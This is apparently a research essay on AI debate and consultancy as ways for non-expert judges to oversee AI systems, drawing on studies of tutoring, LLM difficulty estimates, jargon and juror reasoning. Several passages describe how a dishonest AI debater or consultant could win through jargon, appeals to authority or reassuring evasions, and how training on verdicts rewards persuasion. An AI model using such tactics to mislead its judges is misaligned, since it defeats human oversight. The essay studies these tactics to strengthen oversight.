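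Some of what experts leave out may be knowledge they cannot put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in mathematics tutoring. An AI model, GPT-4o, read conversations in which novice and expert tutors replied to mistakes by children in their first to fifth year of school. It then wrote guidance on how the experts decide what to say. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote their own replies to children's mistakes after reading the model's guidance, guidance that expert tutors had given in interviews, or no guidance. Each group had between 85 and 99 people.

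Guidance that the model inferred from the experts' replies brought novices closer to the experts than the experts' own guidance did. The scores reflect how useful, caring and human the replies seemed, not whether any child learned from them. Even so, the experts' replies evidently contained something that their own guidance left out. A better estimate of what the listener knows would not fix this, because the expert still could not state the missing step.

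### Noticing what the listener has misunderstood

Tutoring is a good test of whether experts adjust explanations that aren't working, because a tutor has only one listener. Jeong, Siler and Chi studied this in *Can Tutors Diagnose Students' Understanding?* (1997) and again in 2004. In the later study, student tutors overestimated how much their pupils correctly understood and underestimated how much they misunderstood.

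If a pupil does not know what a valve in the heart does, a tutor can tell them. But a pupil may believe that blood flows from the heart to the body and straight back, without passing through the lungs. This pupil can still give correct answers about arteries, veins and the heartbeat, so a tutor who is listening for parts of the correct account will hear plenty of them. New facts may not help, because the pupil may fit them into the wrong picture.

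Asking listeners whether they understand doesn't help much either. In *Inferring what the student knows in one-to-one tutoring* (1994), Person, Graesser and colleagues analysed 44 sessions in which graduate students tutored undergraduates on difficult topics in research methods. Students' replies to questions such as "Do you understand?" were very misleading. The quality of the students' own questions was only a marginal sign of how much they understood. The most reliable sign was the quality of their answers to the tutor's questions about the subject.

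This is awkward for debate and consultancy, where the judge asks the questions. Those questions give the AI systems only weak evidence of what the judge understands, and the systems rarely see the judge try to answer a question about the material. In Irving and Askell's informal debate, asking the judge to restate the question might have revealed the misunderstanding that the honest debater missed.

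Human tutoring is very effective despite these failures. In *Learning from human tutoring*, Chi, Siler and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from what tutors do, what students do, or the interaction between them. When tutors had to withhold explanations and feedback and were encouraged to prompt students instead, the students learned just as much. A tutor can therefore succeed without accurately understanding the student's mistakes, if the student does enough of the work. A judge who reads two arguments and picks one may do much less of the work than such a student.

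### How well language models predict what people find hard

It is unclear whether AI explainers would make the same errors. A language model has not had years of practice that could make a subject feel easy, and its training data includes much writing by confused beginners. But the strongest models now exceed nearly all of their users in knowledge of most subjects.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, showed 21 models more than 4,000 exam questions with the correct answers and asked them to rate each question's difficulty. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge reading tests for learners of English, and the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers compared the models' ratings with difficulty levels derived from real test-takers, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

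The average correlation was 0.28. It was highest for SAT mathematics, at 0.41, and lowest for the medical questions, at 0.13. The oldest and weakest models did worst, but beyond a certain level more capability did not help. GPT-4.1 had the best average, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 averaged 0.34. The advanced models also underestimated how hard the questions were, and their ratings fell in a narrow range.

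Li and colleagues use the phrase "curse of knowledge" for part of this, but the results seem to combine two errors. A forecaster with a constant bias weight of 0.4 would estimate a 52% success rate for a question that 20% of people answer correctly, and 88% for one that 80% answer correctly. These estimates are too high and too close together, much like the models' ratings, but they are in the right order. The models often got the order wrong as well, like Nathan and Petrosino's trainee teachers, who had a mistaken idea of what makes a problem hard.

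The models also failed to answer as a weak student would when Li and colleagues prompted them to. Their accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%. Examples of real students' mistakes might have helped, but the simple prompts included none.

Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Take Out Your Calculators*, had more success with role-play. They used 631 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of mathematics in US schools. When they asked models directly what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly, the correlation with the real percentages was close to zero. They then had each model answer every question as 300 imaginary pupils of varying ability, and counted the correct answers. With this method, correlations for individual models ranged from about 0.4 to 0.78, and a combination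 of three models reached 0.82 for the oldest pupils.

The three models in that combination, all from Google's Gemma family, answered only 72% to 83% of the questions correctly. Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 92% correctly, simulated pupils relatively poorly. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that models that are weaker at answering the questions are better at imitating pupils who struggle with them. This would explain why role-play did so little for Li and colleagues' strongest models. But a smaller Llama model that answered 81% correctly simulated pupils worse than a Qwen model that answered 93%, so being weaker at the questions is not enough to make a model a good simulator.

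Even the successful simulations were poor at predicting which mistakes pupils would make. The imaginary pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only 31% to 47% of questions. On a question with four options, picking one of the three wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. For an honest debater, predicting the specific mistake matters more than estimating difficulty, because knowing that 40% of judges will misread clause 19 is of limited use without knowing what they will take it to mean.

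Research on reading has found a similar gap. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and people tend to read unexpected words more slowly. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that words are more predictable to recent models than to human readers, and that the gap is wider for larger models. This is probably because the models store more facts than readers do and retain more of the text they have processed. A sentence that is predictable to a model may therefore surprise a human reader.

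GPT-5 is the newest model in the tests of exam difficulty, and later models may do better. But these results give no reason to expect that greater capability alone will solve the problem.

### Models that expect people to be rational

In the exam studies, the models knew things that the test-takers did not. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) examines choices where the model and the person have the same information, such as whether to take $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems, each of which at least fifteen people had answered.

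They compared the predictions and the real choices with the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest expected value, meaning the average payoff over many repetitions. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions of those choices correlated with the rule at 0.94, but with the real choices at only 0.61. Its predictions were closer to the human choices when it was asked to predict what monkeys would choose than when it was asked about humans.

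Expected value is a narrow standard, because a cautious person who takes a smaller but certain sum has not necessarily made a mistake. Still, the 2024 models were wrong about what people would do. A debater with the same tendency might not warn the judge against an obvious misreading.

People might not notice this error in a model, because they make it too. In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what a person wanted from what that person chose. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97, and both were consistent with assuming that the chooser was rational. Human raters may therefore find a model's view of other people natural, in which case training on their ratings would do little to correct it.

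### AI tutors and mistaken pupils

*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026) cites research in which language models had more trouble identifying reasoning with a misconception than correct reasoning. Human tutors had the same difficulty in the 2004 study by Chi, Siler and Jeong.

*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models as mathematics tutors, with GPT-5-mini playing a pupil who had a particular misconception. After five rounds of tutoring, the pupil attempted a new problem that depended on the same idea. The researchers told the tutor the pupil's actual misconception in some conversations and named a different one in others. The pupil's success rate was almost the same in both cases, so the tutors apparently gave much the same lesson whichever misconception they were told about.

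Another possible explanation is that the simulated pupil was too capable. Li and colleagues found that models told to act as weak students still answer most questions correctly, so GPT-5-mini may have solved the new problem whether or not the tutoring addressed its supposed misconception. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what real students would learn. They used simulated pupils partly because it would be wrong to give struggling children a tutor with a false diagnosis.

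### Being understood and winning

Lee and colleagues' tutors succeed if the pupil can solve a new problem, while a debater succeeds if the judge chooses its answer. Training explainers on these two measures could produce quite different systems, even if both started with the same knowledge of the subject and the listener.

The two rewards do overlap. A debater that leaves out a step the judge needs will tend to lose, and over thousands of debates it can learn to include that step. Training on verdicts could therefore correct some effects of the curse of knowledge even if the debater never forms an accurate picture of what judges know. This is the best reason to expect AI debaters to explain things better than human experts, who seldom get so much feedback.

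However, a debater can learn from a verdict what persuaded the judge, but not what the judge understood. Suppose the debater with the correct answer about the cellar can either explain what "notwithstanding clause 4" means or say that no insurance lawyer would dispute its reading. The figures below are invented.

| What the debater does | Judges who give the right verdict | Judges who could then interpret a similar policy |
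|---|---|---|
| Explains the clause | 70% | 60% |
| Appeals to what lawyers think | 80% | 20% |

Training on verdicts would favour the appeal to lawyers, while training on the new policy would favour the explanation. On this question, the appeal does help more judges reach the right answer. But the debater with the wrong answer can make the same appeal just as easily, whereas it would struggle to give an honest explanation of the clause that supports its side. If both debaters learn to rely on such appeals, the verdict will depend less and less on the policy.

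If a debater appeals to legal authority without giving support, the opponent can ask which lawyers hold that view and which cases support it. But this works only if the judge can tell that the question has gone unanswered, and a non-expert judge may find a list of case names as convincing as an explanation.

Rewarding understanding directly also has problems, because it requires a test, and the result can depend heavily on who marks it. Lee and colleagues scored the same 2,250 conversations in several ways. When the pupil's final answer had to match the correct one exactly, the tutors succeeded 42.1% of the time. When an AI model marked the work and gave credit for sound reasoning, they succeeded 81.3% of the time. Human markers largely agreed with the AI model on a sample, so the stricter score probably missed many real successes. But a tutor trained on such scores would learn to satisfy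 whichever marker the developers chose.

The test must also check whether the judge is right about the subject, not just whether the judge understood the explanation. A dishonest debater could falsely teach the judge that the earlier clause in a policy always takes priority. The judge might understand this rule perfectly, repeat it accurately and apply it to the next policy, yet misinterpret both policies.

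## How explanations create a false sense of understanding

Listeners often fail to notice that an expert has left out a step. People are poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism, and some features of an explanation raise their confidence without helping them understand it.

### Explaining how a zip works

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how something works until they try to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For four of these, they explained in writing how the item works, including how each step causes the next. Finally, they answered a question that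 only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, including national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta. The drop was much smaller for facts and stories, and it did not appear for procedures. This is probably because someone who tries to recall a capital city finds out at once whether they know it, but someone can use a zip every day without discovering that they don't know how the teeth lock together.

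The judge in the flooded cellar case needs both kinds of knowledge. Whether clause 19 mentions rivers is a fact, and the judge can easily tell whether they remember it. How a court would combine two clauses, several rulings and two causes of damage is more like a mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil tested devices rather than arguments, but if the same pattern holds for arguments, judges will notice an information gap more easily than an expertise gap.

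Some of the drop may come from an ambiguous question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people first rate how well they know what a device does, and only later realise that the experimenter is asking how its parts work. When they told some of their 83 students from the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings, the drop was much smaller for a zip and disappeared for a hand-operated air pump. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the everyday example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works, and usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. A judge could make the same mistake when a debater asks whether the argument is clear, and say yes because they know which answer it supports.

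Rozenblit and Keil's main measure compares people's ratings of their own understanding at two times. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change*, an international survey, compared people's ratings with their answers on a test. Over 70% of respondents said they could explain climate change, but only 41% chose the correct definition and explanation from three options each. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, which over 70% said they could explain and at least 63% got right.

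### Jargon and missing steps

Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before reading any explanation. A debate judge reads explanations written to persuade them, which can raise their confidence further. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when technical terms have this effect (*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*).

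One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed. A circular explanation was only that crushing the sweets can produce visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light consists of electromagnetic waves. A complete explanation was that crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, and the energy from its discharges can become visible light.

Adding jargon made circular explanations 0.68 points more satisfying, on a scale where circular explanations averaged about 3 and complete ones a little over 4. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and readers found them harder to understand with it.

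Cruz and Lombrozo propose that jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying because readers notice the gap in the explanation but assume the unfamiliar terms fill it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" also had this effect, so it does not depend on readers learning anything from the terms. Respect for the source does not fully explain the effect, because jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations but made only the circular ones more satisfying.

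Jargon also made readers more confident that they could explain the subject themselves. After they tried, their confidence fell by 0.42 points for the subjects they had read about with jargon and rose slightly for the others. In a subsample that Cruz and Lombrozo examined more closely, only 22% of the explanations people wrote after reading jargon contained any. However, writers underestimated how highly other people would rate their explanations, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Raters gave higher marks to explanations that kept the jargon, so their marks are not a good test of understanding.

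Readers may take unfamiliar terms as a sign that someone else understands the subject, and that belief alone can make them feel that they understand it too. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, people rated their own understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they read that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they read that scientists did not. Relying on experts is often sensible, and jurors do it when they consider a witness's credentials. It is less useful in a debate, where the two AI systems appear equally expert and disagree.

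### Irrelevant neuroscience

Researchers have also tested how a true but useless sentence about the brain affects people's ratings of an explanation. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, in which participants rated explanations of 18 psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones repeated it in other words.

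One of the 18 findings was the curse of knowledge. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans link the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which does not help explain it.

In the 2008 study, adding neuroscience made bad explanations more appealing to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts. Väth and colleagues tested 430 people online, from people without a high school diploma to professors. Neuroscience again raised the ratings given by people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. But it did not help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. This differs from the original result and from Cruz and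 Lombrozo's finding that jargon helps only circular explanations.

The bad explanations explained nothing, yet their ratings were surprisingly close to those of the good ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20. Even some experts gave bad explanations a 2 or 3.

Väth and colleagues also report a classroom experiment that began in 2008. Over the years, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one version of the explanation for the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2.

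| Explanation | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The neuroscience made the good explanation less popular and hardly affected the bad one. This result comes from only one item, and it varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students. Väth and colleagues cite a better estimate from a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that neuroscience has a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. A judge will therefore not accept an argument just because it mentions the brain, but useless technical detail may decide a close case.

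### When simple texts make readers too confident

Jargon can also make people less willing to believe a text. In an experiment with 650 people, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) found in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* that jargon made information about new technologies harder to process, which increased resistance to persuasion. According to Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics*, people who read jargon said things like "I'm not really good at science", while those who read plain versions considered themselves knowledgeable. These results are compatible with Cruz and Lombrozo's, because a reader can find an explanation with jargon more satisfying than a circular one without it and still be reluctant to act on it.

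Research by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues suggests that using plain language as a remedy has a drawback. Lay readers of simplified science texts trusted their own judgement more, and wanted expert advice less, than readers of more technical versions. This is known as the easiness effect. In three of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, jargon made people more inclined to defer to experts, which is consistent with this effect.

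Greater confidence is reasonable if readers have learned more. SciCommBites, a science communication website, describes a study in which people who read simpler summaries of research, written by AI, did better on quizzes and explained the research more accurately. *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025) found that avoiding jargon does not necessarily make readers overestimate their ability to judge a claim. The easiness effect may therefore depend on the text and the reader.

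A quiz on a summary tests only whether people understood it, not whether they could tell if it was wrong. Readers might also be less likely to check a clear but false summary if its clarity persuaded them that they didn't need an expert.

### Longer explanations from language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether longer explanations, which an AI system can easily produce, help people recognise wrong answers. Across the two main experiments, 301 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

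The researchers measured how often a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. People scored about 0.6 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

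In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

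People who saw the exam questions also chose their own answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, so their accuracy was close to the model's. They scored 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM2. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it.

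Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and those models are now old, so people using a current model would have fewer wrong answers to catch. But a longer explanation would not help them catch the rest if it made them more confident in right and wrong answers alike.

### The judge's dilemma

Suppose a cellar flooded from both the drain and the river, and one debater argues that the insurance policy does not cover the damage because "the excluded peril was the efficient proximate cause". A non-expert judge cannot check this. They may assume the phrase settles the matter, or distrust the debater for using it.

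The debater could instead say that the river did most of the damage, so the exclusion for rivers applies. The judge can follow this easily, and it sounds like common sense. But it leaves out the difficult question of whether the court looks only at the main cause. Some courts do, while others refuse cover whenever an excluded cause contributed. A judge who hears the technical version can at least tell that there is law they don't know, but after hearing only the simple version they may feel able to decide without asking.

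A longer explanation could include the missing rule, but the judge would still need to know whether the rule was correct and whether anything else was missing. The dilemma is therefore worse when the judge lacks expertise than when the judge lacks only information, because quoting the missing clause is often enough to supply the information.

These findings may not carry over to debate, because Scharrer, Väth, Steyvers and their colleagues, and Cruz and Lombrozo, gave people explanations with no opponent to criticise them. This setup is closer to consultancy, although a consultancy judge can ask questions. In a debate, the opponent can point out that an explanation is circular, or that a simple one leaves out a rule. Both sides can also write at length and in plain language, so these features may not favour either side.

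One of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments suggests how much criticism might help. After rating an explanation, people tried to answer a follow-up question that required information found only in the complete explanations. Jargon made circular explanations about 0.95 points more satisfying before the question and about 0.55 points more satisfying afterwards, so drawing attention to the missing information removed less than half of the effect. An opponent could do better by explaining exactly what is missing, but the first debater could reply with more jargon.

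If jargon mainly helps explanations that have a gap, it is most useful to a debater who has no good argument. An honest debater with a complete explanation would only make it harder to follow by adding jargon. However, a judge who reads two clear explanations for opposite answers can see that clarity does not prove either one right, a warning that people who read a single text do not get.

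## What jurors understand of a single expert's testimony

A court needs an expert witness because jurors lack specialist knowledge, yet the jurors must decide whether the expert is right. The American jurist Learned Hand raised this problem in 1901, as Hans recounts in *Juries Judging Science* (2025). Psychologists have since studied how jurors judge expert testimony, mostly through mock trials. Their findings are relevant to consultancy, in which a non-expert must also judge one expert's case.

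### Mock trials and their limits

In a mock-jury experiment, researchers give people a summary or video of an invented trial and ask for a verdict. Participants see different versions, which vary in only one or two features, such as the expert's qualifications. If the verdicts differ, those features probably caused the difference. Real trials differ in too many ways to compare like this, and *Jury Decision Making* points out that it is usually impossible to know whether a real jury reached the right verdict.

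Most mock trials have no right verdict, so researchers test whether jurors give more weight to good evidence than to bad. This is a weaker test than measuring accuracy. Debate experiments can measure accuracy directly because the experimenters know the answers.

Participants in mock-jury studies are often students or online volunteers. They may read a few pages where a real juror would hear days of testimony, and they usually decide alone, without deliberating. Their verdicts have no consequences, which *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* offers as one reason an overwhelming majority of its participants voted guilty. Using students may matter less than it seems, since *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* cites research that found no difference between their verdicts and those of other people. But *The Ecological Validity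 of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) found that surprisingly little research had checked whether such results apply to real jurors. Differences between versions of a mock trial are probably more trustworthy than the overall share of guilty verdicts.

### Judging by content or by credentials

Psychologists who study persuasion say that people can judge a message by the quality of its arguments or by outward signs, such as the speaker's credentials, the number of arguments or a friendly manner. Judging the arguments takes both motivation and ability. In a 1981 experiment, people listened to a proposal for a new university exam. Listeners whom the exam would affect were swayed by the quality of the arguments, while the others were swayed by whether a national commission or a school class had written the proposal.

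Jurors are presumably motivated, but they may be unable to follow technical evidence. In *Complex scientific testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel tested whether jurors who can't follow the evidence rely on the expert's credentials instead. They showed 54 adults from around Princeton, New Jersey, an hour-long video of a trial in which a worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. The worker's expert spoke either plainly, about liver disease in rats and mice, or technically, about "hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical testimony conveyed the same information. Some participants saw an expert with degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles, while others saw one with degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer articles.

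| Testimony | Credentials | Verdicts for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs caused the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials almost doubled the jurors' estimate of the likelihood that the chemicals were to blame when the testimony was technical, but gave the expert no advantage when it was plain. The expert with modest credentials did slightly better with plain testimony, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

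The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because each group had only 12 to 16 people. The rates of 91% and 64% correspond to about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.001 for this difference, but these counts give about 0.18, which is not significant. The probability estimates show a clearer effect. In every version, the defence had an expert with strong credentials who gave technical testimony, so jurors who heard the modest expert were comparing him with a better-qualified opponent.

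Jurors answered about seven of ten factual questions correctly, with no difference between the four groups, so those who heard the technical version seem to have remembered the testimony as well as the others. Remembering what an expert said is apparently easier than judging whether it supports the conclusion.

### Which flaws in a study jurors notice

Experts often base their testimony on research, so jurors need to recognise when that research is poor. McAuliff and Duckworth tested whether they can in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010). They gave 223 Californians a 16-page summary of a trial for child sexual abuse. A psychologist testified for the defence about his own experiment on children's memory, in which 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. Some participants read a sound version of the experiment, in which the interviewer did not know its purpose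 and asked half the children neutral questions and the other half misleading ones. The others read a version with one of three flaws.

| Flaw | What changed | Participants who reported this detail correctly | Lower rating than the sound version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing control group | All children got misleading questions | 93% | Yes |
| Confound | Neutral questions covered the main events, misleading ones the minor details | 86% | No significant difference |
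| Biased experimenter | The interviewer knew what results to expect | 90% | No significant difference |

A confound is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. Here, children might have made more mistakes because the questions were misleading or because minor details are harder to remember.

Nearly all participants noticed the relevant facts. For example, nine in ten knew that the interviewer was aware of the expected results, but they did not rate the experiment significantly lower for it. This is an expertise gap, since they had the information but did not see why it mattered. The ratings for the confound and the biased interviewer did not differ significantly from those for the missing control group either, so these flaws may have had a small effect that the study could not detect.

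Even the missing control group had no significant effect on verdicts, and jurors do not reliably notice this flaw. In *Making Science Clear in Court*, an article in the Association for Psychological Science's magazine, the psychologist Margaret Kovera lists it among the flaws that jurors missed in experiments she published with McAuliff in 2008 and 2009. McAuliff and Duckworth, however, report that the 2008 participants noticed the missing control group if they enjoyed demanding thought, and that the 2009 participants gave the flawed study lower ratings but did not change their verdicts.

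McAuliff and Duckworth did not find that jurors who missed a flaw in the psychologist's study trusted it more when a scientific journal had published it. That effect should have appeared if people who cannot judge content always turned to outward signs such as publication. The jurors may have used a different sign, such as the court's decision to let the psychologist testify, or they may simply have believed him.

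People seem to recognise some signs of good research more easily than others. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues gave people short legal cases with summaries of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Both laypeople and people with doctorates considered a study of about 1,000 participants more reliable than one of about 10, but only those with doctorates gave more credit to replications and to meta-analyses, which combine many studies. None of these features changed either group's judgement of the suspect's guilt. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because general research on memory may be of little help in deciding whether a particular suspect is guilty.

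### How jurors read statements of strength

An expert must also convey how strong the evidence is. Forensic scientists increasingly do this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are under one explanation than under another. For example, an expert might testify that the features of a burglar's shoe print are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's shoe made the print than if another shoe did.

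What this implies depends on the other evidence. If a juror previously put the odds that the suspect's shoe made the print at 1 to 100, Bayes' theorem says to multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio:

(1 ÷ 100) × 1,000 = 10.

The new odds are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. The table compares this with two common errors.

| How the juror treats the ratio of 1,000 | Odds that the suspect's shoe made the print | Probability |
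|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| As if it were only 10 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| As the odds themselves | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The error in the last row is the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how likely the explanation was before the expert spoke. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) gives the example that a monkey very probably has two eyes, two arms and two legs, but this doesn't mean that a creature with these features is very probably a monkey.

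Undervaluing the evidence appears to be more common. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and found that people who heard a ratio of one million often changed their beliefs as if it were below ten. Explaining likelihood ratios hardly helped. In one experiment, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 2 of 272 who heard none. These counts leave out people who started from even odds, since for them the prosecutor's fallacy gives the correct answer.

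Some discounting is reasonable, because laboratories make mistakes. Eldridge cites a test in which fingerprint examiners wrongly matched prints from different people 0.17% of the time. At that rate, a reported match could have a likelihood ratio of at most about 590, however rare the pattern. A juror who treats a likelihood ratio of one million as 590 may be reasoning well, but this error rate does not justify treating it as less than ten. Some of the remaining gap may come from how researchers ask the question. For instance, people who answer in whole percentages cannot express a probability between 99% and 100%.

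People can also misunderstand the words experts use. Eldridge describes an experiment in which people compared pairs of statements and judged "match" to be about as strong as a 1 in 10 million chance of coincidence, though forensic examiners often intend it as one of their weakest statements. The participants judged "identification", one of the examiners' strongest statements, to be much weaker than "match". People can also take weak evidence for the prosecution as evidence for the defence, perhaps because they expected something stronger.

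Eldridge nonetheless concludes that jurors rank verbal statements in roughly the right order. Morrison and colleagues are more cautious about numbers, suggesting that people may divide likelihood ratios into small and large, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450, and treat all those on the same side alike. In one experiment, ratios of 5,500 and 5.5 million had much the same effect. If AI advisers stated their confidence as likelihood ratios, judges might not distinguish a strong case from an overwhelming one.

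### Disliking the expert

Likeability is another outward sign that may sway jurors. In earlier experiments, mock jurors found a likeable expert more credible. But the likeable version of the expert also admitted more uncertainty, which is a mark of good evidence, and participants had little other information to go on.

Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, gave 456 people much fuller testimony about whether a convicted murderer would be violent again. In the high-quality version, the psychologist had 14 years of specialist experience, had interviewed the murderer for 15 hours and had a tested accuracy of over 90%. In the low-quality version, the psychologist had two years of general practice, had interviewed him for 30 minutes and had never been tested for accuracy. The expert's likeability also varied, from modest and obliging to condescending and complaining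 that questions were redundant.

Participants found the high-quality evidence more persuasive. They also found the dislikeable expert less persuasive than the others, whatever the quality of the evidence, but the likeable expert had no clear advantage over a neutral one. The effect of likeability did not extend to whether participants chose death or life imprisonment. That choice was related to how valid they thought the expert's field was, how trustworthy they found the expert, and how clear and cautious the opinion was.

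This is encouraging because jurors who had enough relevant information used it. However, the two versions differed greatly, in credentials as well as method, so the experiment does not show that jurors could detect a subtle flaw in the work of a well-qualified expert.

### In defence of juries

Evidence from real trials is more favourable to jurors. Researchers have asked trial judges to record the verdict they would have reached in cases that a jury decided. Hans reports that in the best-known study, from 1966, the judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil cases. They disagreed mostly when the evidence was ambiguous. Other studies found that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor, including when the trial judge rates that strength.

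The 78% agreement between judges and juries needs a baseline, like a judge's accuracy in consultancy. If a trial judge and a jury each convicted 80% of defendants and decided independently, they would agree 68% of the time. Agreement of 78% is more impressive in civil cases if the two sides win about equally often. Most trials also do not depend on difficult science, and when one does, a jury can sometimes decide well without understanding it. Hans mentions a trade secrets case in which the chemistry baffled the jurors, but all except one favoured a sensible verdict because a fair decision did not require a scientist's understanding. A debate judge whose question is about the chemistry itself cannot avoid the science in this way.

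Agreement between judges and jurors would also be poor evidence of accuracy if both made the same mistakes. When Kovera and McAuliff asked trial judges whether they would let an expert testify about a study, 17% would have admitted testimony about a sound study, compared with 11% if the study lacked a control group, 17% if it had a confound and 24% if the experimenter was biased. These differences were not significant, and lawyers were no better at spotting the flaws. Trial judges are highly educated and experienced at weighing testimony, so general ability and practice do not seem to replace knowledge of research methods. Developers who recruit clever people to judge AI systems should therefore not expect general ability alone to make up for a lack of expertise.

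### The expert witness and the AI consultant

An AI consultant resembles an expert witness because it argues for one answer to someone who cannot fully check it. When two experts disagree in court, differences in their training or experience can be a reasonable clue to who is right. Such outward signs are even less useful in consultancy, because the AI has the same reputation whether its answer is correct or incorrect.

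In consultancy, the judge can question the consultant directly, while jurors mostly listen to questions from lawyers. Direct questioning should help when the judge lacks information. It may help less when the judge has the relevant fact but does not see why it matters, like the participants who knew that the interviewer expected certain results. Such a judge might never ask about it. If they did, a dishonest consultant could reply that the interviewer had followed a script, which sounds reassuring but does not rule out bias in the interviewer's tone or in how they recorded the answers.

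An AI consultant may also become more persuasive than any human expert. It can suit its vocabulary to each listener and stay patient through any number of questions, so it can avoid the penalty that Younan and Martire found for an unpleasant manner. Training on thousands of verdicts could teach it when technical language impresses people and when plain language works better. This is a problem unless it helps correct answers more than incorrect ones, and open consultants persuaded Kenton and colleagues' AI judges about equally well whether their answers were correct or incorrect. If people respond in the same way, a more persuasive consultant will make them more confident without making them more accurate.

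## What opposing experts and cross-examination do for jurors

In court, the other side can question an expert or call its own. The US Supreme Court relied on this in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court told trial judges to keep out unreliable science and named three safeguards in case some got through: cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert’s Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys’ and Jurors’ Judgments* (Austin, 2013) reviewed research on all three. AI debate also relies on contrary evidence and questioning by the other side, so trials are its closest human precedent.

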